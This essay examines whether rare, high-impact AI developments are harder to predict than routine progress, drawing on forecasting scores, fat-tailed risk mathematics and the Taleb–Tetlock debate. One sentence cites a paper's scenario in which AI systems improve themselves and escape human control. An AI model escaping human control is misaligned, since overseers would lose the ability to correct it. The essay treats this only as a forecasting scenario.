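# Are rare, high-impact AI developments harder to predict than routine progress?

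## What is being compared, and what it means to predict it

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, by what date, and with what consequences. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around these estimates, which researchers produce by extending past trends, surveying experts, running forecasting tournaments and building models of the economy. A common view holds that forecasters can predict steady progress, for example by extending a line of test scores by a year or two, but cannot predict a breakthrough, a society-changing system or a major accident. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and human researchers checked, says that extrapolating a trend assumes continuity and so cannot predict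 the breakthroughs or plateaus that would interrupt it.

The claim looks plausible when two forecasts are compared. The first is the best score that any AI system will reach next year on an existing benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for marking them. The forecaster has a series of past scores, a scale with a top and a bottom, and an answer within twelve months. The second is the year in which AI transforms the economy. Here the forecaster has no earlier case, no agreed rule for deciding when it has happened, and perhaps decades to wait. Sempere (2023) points out in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that forecasters improve by predicting, checking and correcting, and that distant questions allow very few of those rounds. Forecasting habits that work well over months may also mislead over decades.

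But this contrast mixes several differences. The economic transformation is rarer than a new benchmark score, further off, and much more vaguely specified, so if forecasters do worse on it, rarity may not be the reason. A benchmark score twenty years from now might be just as hard to predict. A fairer comparison keeps the horizon and the precision of the question the same, for instance by pairing a benchmark score with a major accident, both next year and each with a written rule for settling the answer.

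Benchmark scores are also less tidy than they look. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes a score, slightly simplified, as

Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where θ is the model's underlying ability, p the way the testers prompt the model or equip it with tools, r the computing budget they allow it while it works, j the judge or marking procedure, and ε random error. The function h belongs to one version of one benchmark. A score can therefore rise because the testers were more generous with computing, while the model stayed the same. To put a date on a future event, Costa argues, a forecaster needs three more things: a defined target, a variable along which progress runs (such as the computing power that goes into training) and a threshold at which the target counts as reached. For a benchmark these are usually easy to supply. For "AI transforms the economy"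 each is a judgment call, and two careful people can make it differently.

### Kinds of rare development

The term "rare developments" covers events that have little in common. A new technical idea, such as a better way to train a model, starts with a few researchers and may show no effects for years. A sudden gain in one ability occurs when a model can do something that its smaller predecessors could not. Researchers call the ability emergent if extrapolating from the smaller models gave no sign of it. A major accident depends on much besides the model, including who deployed it, what they connected it to and which safeguards failed. There is no obvious reason to expect these events to be equally hard to predict.

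Then there is the system that transforms society, and for this the literature has a term, transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a more detailed version, under which any one of these would qualify:

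- AI systems that could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition;
- AI systems that could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of the world's wages;
- a technology that is itself built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that becomes the main driver of such a transition.

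None of these requires a machine with the full range of human abilities. A system that did nothing except speed up science could qualify.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encountered this definition underestimated the change it describes, probably because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the original industrial revolution was far larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars.

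Other work defines "transformative AI" differently. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) used the term for AI that transforms society by replacing humans in at least 50% of economically useful work. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four existing definitions and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous. They objected that the one based on useful work gives only a lower bound and that it is unclear what counts as economically useful. They proposed levels based on how broad and how irreversible the change is. Two forecasts may therefore give different dates for "transformative AI" without contradicting each other.

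### Rarity, impact and abruptness

Rarity concerns how often events of a kind have happened. Impact is how much they change, and abruptness is how fast the change comes compared with what went before. The word "breakthrough" suggests all three, but an event can have one without the others. Karnofsky counts two transitions of transformative size in about 10,000 years of history, and both took generations. Electrification was a smaller change whose impact was also slow. According to historical research cited by Sarma and colleagues, productivity gains in US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. A change can also be abrupt but have little impact, as when an AI system leaps ahead on one obscure test and nothing changes outside the laboratory.

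So a transformative system could arrive through routine progress. Suppose, for illustration, that AI replaces humans in 5% of economically useful work today and that the share rises by a steady three percentage points a year. After fifteen years it reaches 50%, and the world has transformative AI in the sense of the 2019 survey. Anyone could have predicted the date by extending the trend. The size of an event alone therefore does not make it unpredictable, though whether real progress is this steady is an empirical question.

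Abrupt change is easy to confuse with high-impact change. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts a "normal science" path, on which AI resembles electricity or computing and institutions adapt as it spreads, with a rupture in which AI systems improve themselves in feedback loops and escape human control. One of its tests is whether simple scaling models still predict performance. If they do, AI remains on the normal path. The fifteen-year example counts as normal throughout by this test, even though AI takes over half of human work, because the test detects abruptness rather than impact. However, the paper predicts a mixed outcome, in which institutions can govern the typical effects of AI but the extreme risks may have no precedent.

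### Whether, when, how large and in what form

Predicting an event can also mean predicting whether it happens, when it happens, how large its effects are, or what form it takes. For example, over a long enough period, it is almost certain that an airliner will crash somewhere. The number of deaths on board is also fairly predictable, since it is limited by the number of seats; Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, puts a typical toll at between 100 and 400. But nobody can predict the date of the next crash, or whether the cause will be ice, a software fault or a tired pilot.

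AI forecasts tend to combine predictions of whether a development will happen, when it will happen, and how large its effects will be. The claim that AI will transform society some day can never be proven wrong, because there is always more time for it to come true, so forecasters attach a date. In 2016, for example, Karnofsky gave transformative AI a probability of at least 10% within twenty years. His forecast covers both whether and when it will arrive, and partly how large its effects will be, because the definition sets a minimum size. If the forecast fails, it may have been wrong about any of the three.

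"When" can mean when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, or when it starts to have measurable effects on society. Sarma and colleagues imagine a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, in their usage a system that does most economically valuable work at or above human level) by 2030, and an economist who predicts no major impact on labour until 2045. Both could be right. The gap between the stages might be decades long, as it was for electric power, or much shorter, as it was for the chatbot ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

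It is often harder to predict what form a development will take than whether it will happen. Karnofsky says his estimate relies on there being many possible paths to transformative AI, some of which do not depend on copying most of what a human brain does. Suppose there are five independent paths, each with a 10% chance of success by some date. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, but a forecaster who has to name the path in advance has at most a 10% chance of being right. Real paths are not independent, since a general slowdown in research would hurt them all, so the chance that at least one succeeds would usually be lower than 41%. Even so, a forecaster can be fairly confident that an event will happen while having very little idea what it will look like.

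### How to score a forecast

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days that get that forecast. Checking this takes many forecasts, because one day's weather can't show whether 30% was right. A good forecaster must be calibrated, but calibration is far from sufficient. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

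The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards forecasters for committing themselves. For each yes-or-no question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the result:

- 80% stated, the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- 30% stated, the event does not happen: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The forecaster's score is the average, here 0.065. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and answering "50%" to everything earns 0.25.

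Both tools work less well for rare events. Researchers need hundreds of forecasts to check whether events a forecaster puts at 1% happen one time in a hundred, and a first-ever event has no others of its kind to count. They can pool it with unrelated events to which the same person gave 1%, but then they assume that skill on ordinary questions carries over. Sarma and colleagues warn that calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented ones.

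The Brier score has a different weakness. Suppose some kind of accident has a true chance of 1% a year, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. In the long run, the first forecaster averages a score of 0.0099 and the second 0.00998. The second underestimates the risk by a factor of ten but scores worse by less than one ten-thousandth of a point, a difference too small to distinguish from noise in any tournament of realistic length.

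A raw score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. Someone who predicts every day that no earthquake will destroy the city will have a nearly perfect Brier score for decades without showing any skill, because a fixed rule would do as well. Statisticians therefore measure skill as the improvement over a baseline. If the baseline scores 0.20 and the forecaster scores 0.10, the forecaster has halved the baseline's error.

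For yes-or-no events, the usual baseline is the past frequency. For a quantity that changes over time, the two obvious baselines are "no change" and "the trend continues". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places results from many benchmarks on one capability scale, on which the best systems had been gaining about 0.55 units a year. Extending that trend for three years adds 1.65 units and gives a score of around 4.4 by October 2028, whereas "no change" would leave it near 2.75. A more elaborate forecast deserves credit to the extent that it is more accurate than the trend's 4.4. The paper calls this extrapolation naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Obstacles could slow progress, or AI systems could speed it up by contributing to AI research.

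For large and distant events, even the choice of baseline is disputed. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about two centuries, and if that is the trend, a forecast of radical change needs strong evidence. Over all of economic history, however, growth has mostly accelerated. *Forecasting transformative AI*, a later series of essays by Karnofsky, cites a projection of that longer pattern that implies "explosive" growth, above 30% a year, somewhere between 2043 and 2065. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Assuming that the trend continues can therefore produce two incompatible forecasts, depending on where the trend begins. Karnofsky uses the explosive projection to question whether steady growth should be the neutral assumption, not as a main forecast, and he seems right on that narrower point.

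### Thin tails and fat tails

Calibration and the Brier score, as forecasters use them for yes-or-no questions, measure how well they predict whether something happens. Predicting how large it will be is a separate problem that depends on how the sizes of events are distributed. Human height has thin tails, meaning that extreme values are so rare and so close to the ordinary range that no single person can noticeably shift the average of a large group. Wealth has fat tails, so one billionaire can have more money than everyone else in a sample combined. *The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb et al., 2014) makes a similar comparison with body weight, noting that no one weighs more than ten average adults, but one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people combined.

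Taleb illustrates the difference between thin and fat tails with two examples. If the heights of two randomly chosen people add up to 4.1 metres, which is very unlikely, the most probable explanation is that each is 2.05 metres tall. If two people together own $36 million, it is far more likely that one has almost all of it and the other about a thousand dollars than that each has $18 million. An extreme total comes from several fairly unusual cases at once when tails are thin, but usually from a single case when they are fat.

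Past experience is therefore a much better guide to height than to wealth. A few hundred measurements give a good estimate of a population's average height, but a few hundred bank balances may miss the few fortunes that determine average wealth. If harm from AI accidents is distributed like wealth, a forecaster could accurately predict the number of accidents each year and still be far off on the total damage, because most of it would come from one event that is not yet in the record.

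## What fat-tailed outcomes imply for forecasting

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes on probability, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting tournaments, have long disputed whether someone who predicts the number of accidents well can also predict their damage. They first worked on the question together, and in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013) they separated yes-or-no outcomes, such as who wins an election, from open-ended ones, such as how many people a war kills. An extract in Hedge Fund Alpha uses the First World War as an example. A few observers saw early in the twentieth century that Europe's great powers might fight, but almost nobody foresaw a war that would kill twenty million people.

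Taleb went on to argue that skill at yes-or-no questions is close to useless for open-ended ones. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2020) describes a trader who predicts that the market will go up while holding a position that pays if it goes down. The prediction and the position are consistent. Suppose the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%. A rise is more likely, but the average move is 0.7% − 3% = −2.3%, so a bet on a fall makes sense.

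By Taleb's account, the same mistake cost the bank Morgan Stanley $10 billion. In 2007, it wanted protection against a "collapse" in real estate, but took a position that gained from a mild decline and lost from a severe one. The bank therefore lost money even though it was right about the crisis.

### The arithmetic beyond a threshold

Let X be the size of a loss, K a threshold, and P(x) the probability that the loss exceeds x. A tournament question asks for P(K). An insurer needs the part of the expected loss that comes from events above K:

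G = ∫ x f(x) dx, from K to infinity

where f is the probability density of X. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, split this into two terms:

G = K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, again from K to infinity

The two terms come from splitting any loss above K into the first K dollars and the excess. A loss above K has probability P(K), so the first K dollars contribute K × P(K), which is the first term. Each dollar of the excess, at level x, is lost only if the whole loss exceeds x, which has probability P(x). Adding up these probabilities from K upwards gives the integral. Someone who budgets $1 million for "a 1% chance of losing $100 million or more" has counted only the first term.

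How much this matters depends on the shape of the tail. In an exponential tail, P(x) = e^(−x/m), the probability falls by the same factor with every additional million dollars. The integral is then m × P(K). If P(K) is 1%, K equals m × ln 100, or about 4.6m, so the total is (1 + 1/4.6) × K × P(K), or about 1.2 × K × P(K). In a Pareto tail, P(x) = (L/x)^α, the probability falls by the same factor each time the loss doubles. L sets the scale, and the tail index α is smaller for fatter tails. For α above 1, the integral is K × P(K)/(α − 1), so the total is α/(α − 1) × K × P(K).

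The table applies this to a loss that has a 1% chance of exceeding $100 million. The last column gives the threshold that the loss has a 0.5% chance of exceeding.

| Tail | Expected loss from events above $100 million | Multiple of K × P(K) | Loss with a 0.5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $1.2 million | 1.2 | $115 million |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | $3 million | 3 | $159 million |
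| Pareto, α = 1.1 | $11 million | 11 | $188 million |

Three perfectly calibrated forecasters could each assign a 1% probability to a different risk, and their insurers' expected losses could still differ by a factor of nine. The difference depends on the tail index, α, with lower values meaning that extreme losses are more likely. For the "80/20" pattern, in which 20% of people own 80% of the land, Taleb puts α at about 1.16, which makes the average loss beyond a given threshold over 7 times that threshold. When α is 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite, and Taleb and his co-authors place pandemics and wars in this class.

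Rarity itself does little to make the simple product less accurate. If the threshold rises until the probability is 0.01%, the multiple for the exponential tail falls from 1.2 to 1.1, so the product becomes slightly more accurate. For a Pareto tail with index 1.1, the multiple is 11 at every threshold.

The last column shows how the corresponding loss changes when a forecaster revises the probability from 1% to 0.5%. The loss rises by 15% under the exponential tail and by 88% under the fattest one. If the forecaster instead revises the probability to 0.1%, the loss grows by a factor of 1.5 under the exponential tail and about 8 under the fattest. This matters to anyone who must build to a stated level of safety, as the Dutch do with their dykes.

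Taleb and his co-authors go further by treating the forecaster's probability as itself uncertain. They describe the uncertainty with a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with two parameters, a and b) and show that the average of the corresponding threshold is infinite unless α exceeds 1/a. Their mathematics is right, but the result depends heavily on a. If a forecaster's uncertainty centres on 1% with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, a is 1 and the average threshold is infinite for any α of 1 or less. If the standard deviation is 0.44 points instead, a is 5 and the average is finite for any α above 0.2. A more accurate probability therefore helps to locate the threshold, even when the tail is very fat.

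### Does a good probability say anything about the damage?

Taleb and colleagues claim that skill at predicting P(K) "provides no information" on G. Their best support for this is that the two can move in opposite directions. In a lognormal distribution, which tends to arise when many random factors multiply together, widening the spread while keeping the average fixed makes outcomes above the average less likely but increases their share of the expected value. When the spread parameter is 0.5, these outcomes have a 40% chance and supply 60% of the expected value. At 2, they have a 16% chance and supply 84%, and at 4, they have about a 2% chance and supply 98%. Taleb compares this with venture capital, where a riskier project is less likely to succeed but pays more if it does. A forecaster who looked only at the chance of success would think the riskier project had worse prospects. For such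 reasons, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* even says that under some distributions, a good record on yes-or-no forecasts is likely to be a reverse indicator of real performance.

The claim of "no information" is still too strong. If the shape of the tail stays the same, G is proportional to P(K), so a forecaster who correctly doubles the probability also correctly doubles the expected loss. The identity also supports the other side, because its integral is a sum of yes-or-no probabilities, one for each threshold above K. Somebody who got all of them right would know G exactly.

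When the tail is fat enough, most of the expected loss depends on probabilities so small that no forecaster has a record on them. In the table's exponential case, thresholds with less than a 0.1% chance of being exceeded contribute a tenth of the integral. They contribute 46% when α = 1.5 and 81% when α = 1.1.

Taleb's alternative is to estimate the shape of the tail, because averages of fat-tailed data are unreliable. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, estimate that a sample average from an 80/20 distribution needs about 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 from a normal distribution. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, lets analysts estimate the tail index, which describes how quickly larger events become less likely, from a moderate number of extreme cases. They can then extrapolate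 to losses larger than any on record. An analyst can therefore know a good deal about a class of events, such as pandemics, without being able to predict the size of the next one.

### The reply from the tournaments

In the same 2020 paper, Taleb and his co-authors called "superforecasting" a masquerade and said that its supporters were using sports-like contests to estimate tail risks. Superforecasters are people selected for their high measured accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments were never meant to estimate tail risks. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had sponsored them to help analysts give better probabilities on geopolitical questions that would soon be settled.

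The organisers also chose questions of middling difficulty, about events that experts judged beforehand to be between 10% and 90% likely. They asked, for example, whether the Assad regime would fall in 2013, how far apart German and Spanish bond yields would move, and how many casualties naval clashes in the South China Sea would cause. A question about whether a nuclear war would kill 100 million people tomorrow was no use to them, because everyone would get it right.

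On more than 400 forecasting questions over four years, Tetlock's team had average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than its comparison groups, including a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) attributes the success to training against cognitive biases, teamwork, grouping the best performers together, and better ways of combining forecasts. These results are evidence about forecasting in the middle of the probability scale.

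*False Dichotomy Alert* acknowledges this limit. It says there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of its methods to fall towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody has tested how rare events must be before the benefit disappears.

Skill at forecasting rare events is hard to measure, partly because luck can affect scores more than skill does. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) separates a forecaster's score into a penalty for stating the wrong probability and an "exposure" to how events happen to turn out, which averages out only over many questions. If one forecaster states the true probability p and another states a tenth of it, they need roughly 20(1 − p)/p independent questions for their average Brier scores to differ by two standard errors. That is about 46 questions at p = 30%, nearly 2,000 at 1%, and nearly 200,000 at 0.01%.

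Tetlock and colleagues suggest the logarithmic score for rare catastrophes because it severely penalizes a forecaster for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens. The Brier score, as the earlier accident example showed, barely separates someone who says 0.1% from someone who correctly says 1%. On the logarithmic score, the first forecaster does 25% worse on average, but telling the two apart still takes about 1,100 questions, down from about 2,000 with the Brier score.

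They also try to show that the two research programmes are compatible, using a framework that distinguishes correct alarms from false ones. In their illustrative figures, superforecasters who want to catch 84% of real threats must accept false alarms in 50% of harmless cases, and ordinary forecasters must accept them in 67%. Better forecasting reduces the false alarms for a given level of safety, while under Taleb's programme, policymakers would tolerate more of them. Policymakers can use better forecasts and still decide how many false alarms to tolerate.

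But these figures look much worse when real threats are rare. If half of 1,000 candidate threats are real, the superforecasters catch 420 and raise 250 false alarms. If only ten are real, they catch about eight and raise 495 false alarms, or 59 for each threat caught. Ordinary forecasters would raise 79 for each threat caught. So even if forecasting skill carried over undiminished to rare events, which its own defenders doubt, a policymaker would gain much less from it.

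Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo admit that "there are frivolous risk claims" and want to reserve strict precaution for systemic risks from processes that multiply, such as contagion. Tetlock and his co-authors reply that somebody has to decide which claims are frivolous, and that this requires judging their probability, whether or not anyone writes down a number. Without that judgment, they argue, a group with a sufficiently frightening story could veto genetically modified crops or a particle accelerator.

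This seems right for new technologies. Taleb's criterion works well for a disease, because we know that infections multiply. It is harder to apply when we don't know how a system might fail. Someone then has to judge how likely failures are to spread, and that judgment is a probability forecast.

### What neither side answered

In their 2023 reply, Taleb and colleagues apologised for not answering most of these points, which they said their earlier papers had covered. They repeated that decisions should rest on the shape of the whole distribution. But a government cannot decide from the shape alone how to divide its spending between threats, and they did not directly answer the argument about tacit probabilities.

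They asked in turn what anybody gains when a forecaster refines the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock's side had used the example of a US president who, in the autumn of 2019, raises the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. The examples do not really conflict. If the distribution of losses from the event stays the same, going from 15% to 17% raises the expected loss by about 13%, which may well make no practical difference, while going from 1% to 10% multiplies it by ten.

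Tetlock's side never supplied the link between P(K) and G that Taleb demanded. It also had no record of success on rare events, although Tetlock and others were then launching studies of forecasts about existential risks. *False Dichotomy Alert* accepts that estimating a tail requires forecasters to give whole distributions of outcomes, and that these forecasts need different scoring rules. The paper thus concedes a good part of Taleb's technical point, but it leaves open whether anyone can estimate tails well.

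Some of the exchange was about credentials, which would not settle the mathematical dispute. Tetlock and his co-authors challenged Taleb to publish the performance of his strategies for hedging against extreme losses. Taleb and his co-authors replied that one track record proves nothing, and asked why such good forecasters were not rich.

The two sides also disagree about what Taleb and Tetlock's 2013 paper claimed. *False Dichotomy Alert* cites it as recognising that the programmes are complementary. The 2023 reply reads it as claiming the exact opposite for fat-tailed variables, and says this is why Taleb declined to take part in the IARPA exercise. The 2013 paper's abstract is closer to Taleb's reading. It warns that protecting open-ended exposures with yes-or-no bets "can be disastrous" and does not mention complementarity. A few pages after citing the 2013 paper in support, *False Dichotomy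 Alert* also says that the paper tried to integrate the two views and failed.

Tetlock gave more of his side in Twitter posts collected on Taleb's website. He wrote that in 2013 he and Taleb had worked on a continuum of predictability, from white swans to black swans, and that their views had almost converged. He also said he had invited Taleb to help IARPA design exercises sensitive to tail risks. The two men probably agreed about the difference between yes-or-no and open-ended outcomes but never about what follows from it.

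### Would artificial general intelligence be a black swan?

Taleb defines a black swan as an unexpected event that has an extreme impact and that people later explain as though it had been predictable. McAleese (2022) applies the idea to artificial general intelligence in *AGI as a Black Swan Event*, a post on the forum LessWrong. McAleese argues that if AGI is a black swan, its date and effects will be hard to predict, its impact could be extreme, and past experience will be of little use. McAleese presents this as one way of modelling the future and acknowledges that the model may not fit.

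The argument is partly circular because black swans are unpredictable by definition, so anyone who grants that AGI is one has already granted that forecasters will not see it coming. The argument still needs evidence that AGI is a black swan, and a commenter named Shmi objected that it is not. Shmi wrote that people have predicted AGI "for ages", though not its exact shape and timing. McAleese partly concedes this by calling AGI a known unknown and saying that black swans are usually unknown unknowns.

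The objection shows that "black swan" is a poor label for AGI. An event that research institutes, companies and governments discuss in advance is not a surprise in the way that black swans were to Europeans who had seen only white ones. Society of Actuaries (2013) distinguishes true black swans from rare events of large scale and impact, and AGI would fit the second description much better. The COVID-19 pandemic would also fit it. *False Dichotomy Alert* calls the pandemic only "grayish" because microbiology textbooks had warned of such an event twenty years earlier.

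But Shmi makes an exception for shape and timing, so the claim is only that AGI will happen, not when, in what form or with how large an effect. An event can be widely expected and still be fat-tailed. Taleb and his co-authors count pandemics among the most fat-tailed events there are, and everybody expects another pandemic. Long public discussion of AGI therefore does not make the scale of its consequences easier to predict.

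Taleb recommends becoming resilient to black swans instead of trying to predict them. McAleese doubts that this would work against AGI and prefers to imagine a wide range of scenarios in advance, so that fewer events come as a surprise.

### Dates, fixed losses and ceilings

The identity concerns the size of outcomes, so McAleese's claim about the date of AGI does not follow from it. "Will AGI exist by 2035?" is a yes-or-no question with a bounded score, however large the consequences. Taleb makes the same distinction in medicine, where whether a patient survives a stated period is a yes-or-no outcome but how long the patient survives is not.

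A waiting time can nevertheless have a fat tail of its own. Suppose a measured capability must grow tenfold and grows exponentially at a constant but unknown rate r, so the wait is ln 10/r. Let r follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.5 a year. The median wait is 6.6 years, but the wait has a 9% chance of exceeding 50 years and a 4.5% chance of exceeding 100. For long waits, doubling the length roughly halves the probability, which is a Pareto tail with an index of 1. The average wait is therefore infinite, so a forecaster can give a sensible median, or a probability for any particular year, but not an expected date.

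This tail comes from growth rates near zero and consists entirely of late arrivals, since a wait cannot be shorter than zero. For someone planning today, it makes little difference whether a development arrives in 150 years or 300, whereas a loss ten times larger does ten times the damage. People who worry about being caught unprepared are concerned with early arrivals, to which the fat-tail argument does not apply. Early arrivals may still be hard to predict for other reasons.

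Fat tails also stop mattering when every version of an event does the same amount of harm. Taleb says the probability is enough if the impact is constant above K. Human extinction nearly meets this condition. Leaving aside future generations, it would kill about eight billion people whatever the cause, so a 0.1% chance means an expected eight million deaths, and a 1% chance means eighty million. The only difficulty left is estimating the probability, where a tenfold error makes the expected deaths wrong by the same factor and there is no record to correct it.

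A loss with a ceiling falls between a fixed loss and an open-ended one. For example, an accident cannot kill more people than are alive. A ceiling makes the expected loss finite, but it helps less the further it is above the threshold. Suppose the tail index for deaths is 0.5, which would make the expectation infinite without a ceiling. For a threshold of eight million deaths, a thousandth of the population, the expected toll is still 62 times K × P(K). For a threshold of 800 million, a tenth of the population, it is 5.3 times K × P(K), and it could not exceed ten times K × P(K) under any distribution.

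Taleb is justified in treating losses with a very high maximum as if they had no limit, as he does for the number of victims in catastrophes. But his objection to forecasting only whether losses will pass a threshold is much weaker when the question already concerns a disaster on the scale of humanity. The probability that AI will kill at least a tenth of the population determines the expected toll of such a disaster to within a factor of ten, because the toll can't exceed the whole population. The probability of an AI accident costing at least $1 million narrows the expected cost far less, because the worst case might be a million times larger.

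### Do AI's effects have fat tails?

There is little direct evidence that the effects of AI are fat-tailed. McAleese suggests that the most extreme effect of AI could outweigh all its other effects together, but supports this with comparisons to earthquakes, wars and private fortunes, and offers no figures on AI. Taleb's 2020 paper lists many fat-tailed variables, including the size and income of firms, operational losses, earthquake damage and deaths in war. AI is not on the list, but some of the entries are relevant to it. Firms will collect much of the money that AI earns, so its commercial benefits may well be spread as unequally as the size and income of firms. If armies use AI, any deaths it contributes to will be counted among war deaths, which are already fat-tailed. Neither point gives a tail index for accidents caused by AI systems themselves.

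Uncertainty about growth is a more general reason to expect fat tails. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo show that when a quantity grows as e^(rt), modest uncertainty in the rate r can produce enormous uncertainty in the result. If r is exponentially distributed with average g, the quantity after t years has a Pareto tail with index 1/(gt). At an average rate of 0.5 a year, the index falls from 2 after one year to 1 after two, and from then on the expected value is infinite.

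Their algebra describes the spread of a disease, but it applies to any exponential trend, including those used to forecast routine AI progress. The same series can then be easy to extrapolate for a year and have no meaningful average a few years later. This result depends on giving very high growth rates some probability. If the growth rate has a known maximum, so does the quantity, and if the rate is normally distributed, the quantity is lognormal, with a milder tail than a Pareto distribution. How fat the tail is therefore depends on how fast the trend could grow, and forecasters disagree about that.

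Whether harms have fat tails also depends on how they combine. Taleb and his co-authors contrast car crashes with infections, because one infection causes another and one crash does not. Damage tends to have thin tails when it adds up and fat tails when it multiplies. By this test, a chatbot that gives one customer bad advice resembles a car crash, while a fault shared by every copy of a widely used model, or a program that spreads from computer to computer, is closer to an infection. AI's harms probably include both kinds, and an estimate based on the common, separate ones would give no information about those that spread.

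To measure the tail directly, researchers would need a record of AI losses by size, with enough large ones to estimate a tail index. They would also have to assume that future losses come from the same process as past ones. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo doubt this assumption even for pandemics, because growing global travel has made the past intervals between them unreliable for estimating present risk. The assumption is weaker still for AI, where the systems and their uses change within months. Researchers have begun to apply extreme value theory to the behaviour of individual models, which they can sample repeatedly, but they cannot enlarge the sample of real disasters this way.

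## Whether breakthroughs can be foreseen, and how often technologies have jumped

Fat tails make it hard to predict how large an event's effects will be. The philosopher Karl Popper raised a different doubt, about whether anyone can predict a discovery at all. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was the belief, which he associated with Marxism, that history follows laws from which scholars can work out the future. Mises Wire, an online magazine, gives the core of his argument in three steps:

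1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. No rational method can predict the future growth of human knowledge.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. The blog essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's reason for it, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." Anyone who could have explained in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have invented it. Popper also argued more formally that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them.

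Under this argument, people can still predict that a discovery will happen, though not its full content. A mathematician with no idea how to prove a conjecture can say there is an 80% chance that somebody will prove it within twenty years. Popper accepted conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He denied only that anyone could predict history to the extent that new knowledge shapes it.

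Popper's argument also applies to routine progress. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled regularly for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. The chip designer Jim Keller describes this as a series of separate S-curves, each of which begins with a new technique and flattens as that technique reaches its limits. By this reasoning, nobody in 1989 could have described the techniques of 2010, but they could have roughly forecast the number of transistors. Intel's 486 chip of 1989 had about 1.2 million, and doubling that every two years gives 1.7 billion by 2010. In that year, Intel's largest desktop chip had about 1.2 billion and its largest server chip 2.3 billion. The forecast worked because it didn't require knowing what the new techniques would be.

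Popper warned that trends are not laws and last only as long as the conditions behind them. Population growth, for example, might continue for centuries and then change within a decade. Anyone who extrapolates Moore's law is therefore assuming that new ideas will keep arriving at about the usual rate. Whether that assumption is sound is an empirical question, so we can't settle it with Popper's logic.

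### New ideas and gradual improvement

A similar argument came up in 2021, when the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online whether AI would progress smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in sudden leaps. One commenter divided progress into "qualitatively new ideas" and incremental improvement of existing technology, and said the new ideas are much less predictable. The commenter expected new ideas to change the slope of a trend more often than they cause a jump, because turning an idea into a product takes a lot of detailed work and the first version is often only slightly better than what it replaces. Extrapolation would then work until the next new idea arrives.

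Christiano replied that new technologies usually start out worse than the old ones. In a large field, people notice and invest in a new technology well before it catches up, so an observer can compare its performance with the old one's and see roughly when it will overtake it. He also argued that when a goal is obviously valuable, many people pursue it and progress is mostly gradual. The commenter objected that this depends on how broadly the field is defined. Hardly anyone was working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but a fair number of people were working on flight in general, including balloons and airships.

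They disagreed less about short forecasts. The commenter accepted that AI progress over the next year should be fairly predictable, but would not be very surprised if a new idea changed the field within a decade. Christiano thought it fairly likely that AI would look quite different in twenty years, but rather unlikely that it would in five. If a trend-changing idea has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, the chance that at least one arrives is 40% over ten years and 64% over twenty. Extrapolating the trend would then usually work for one year ahead but probably fail over two decades.

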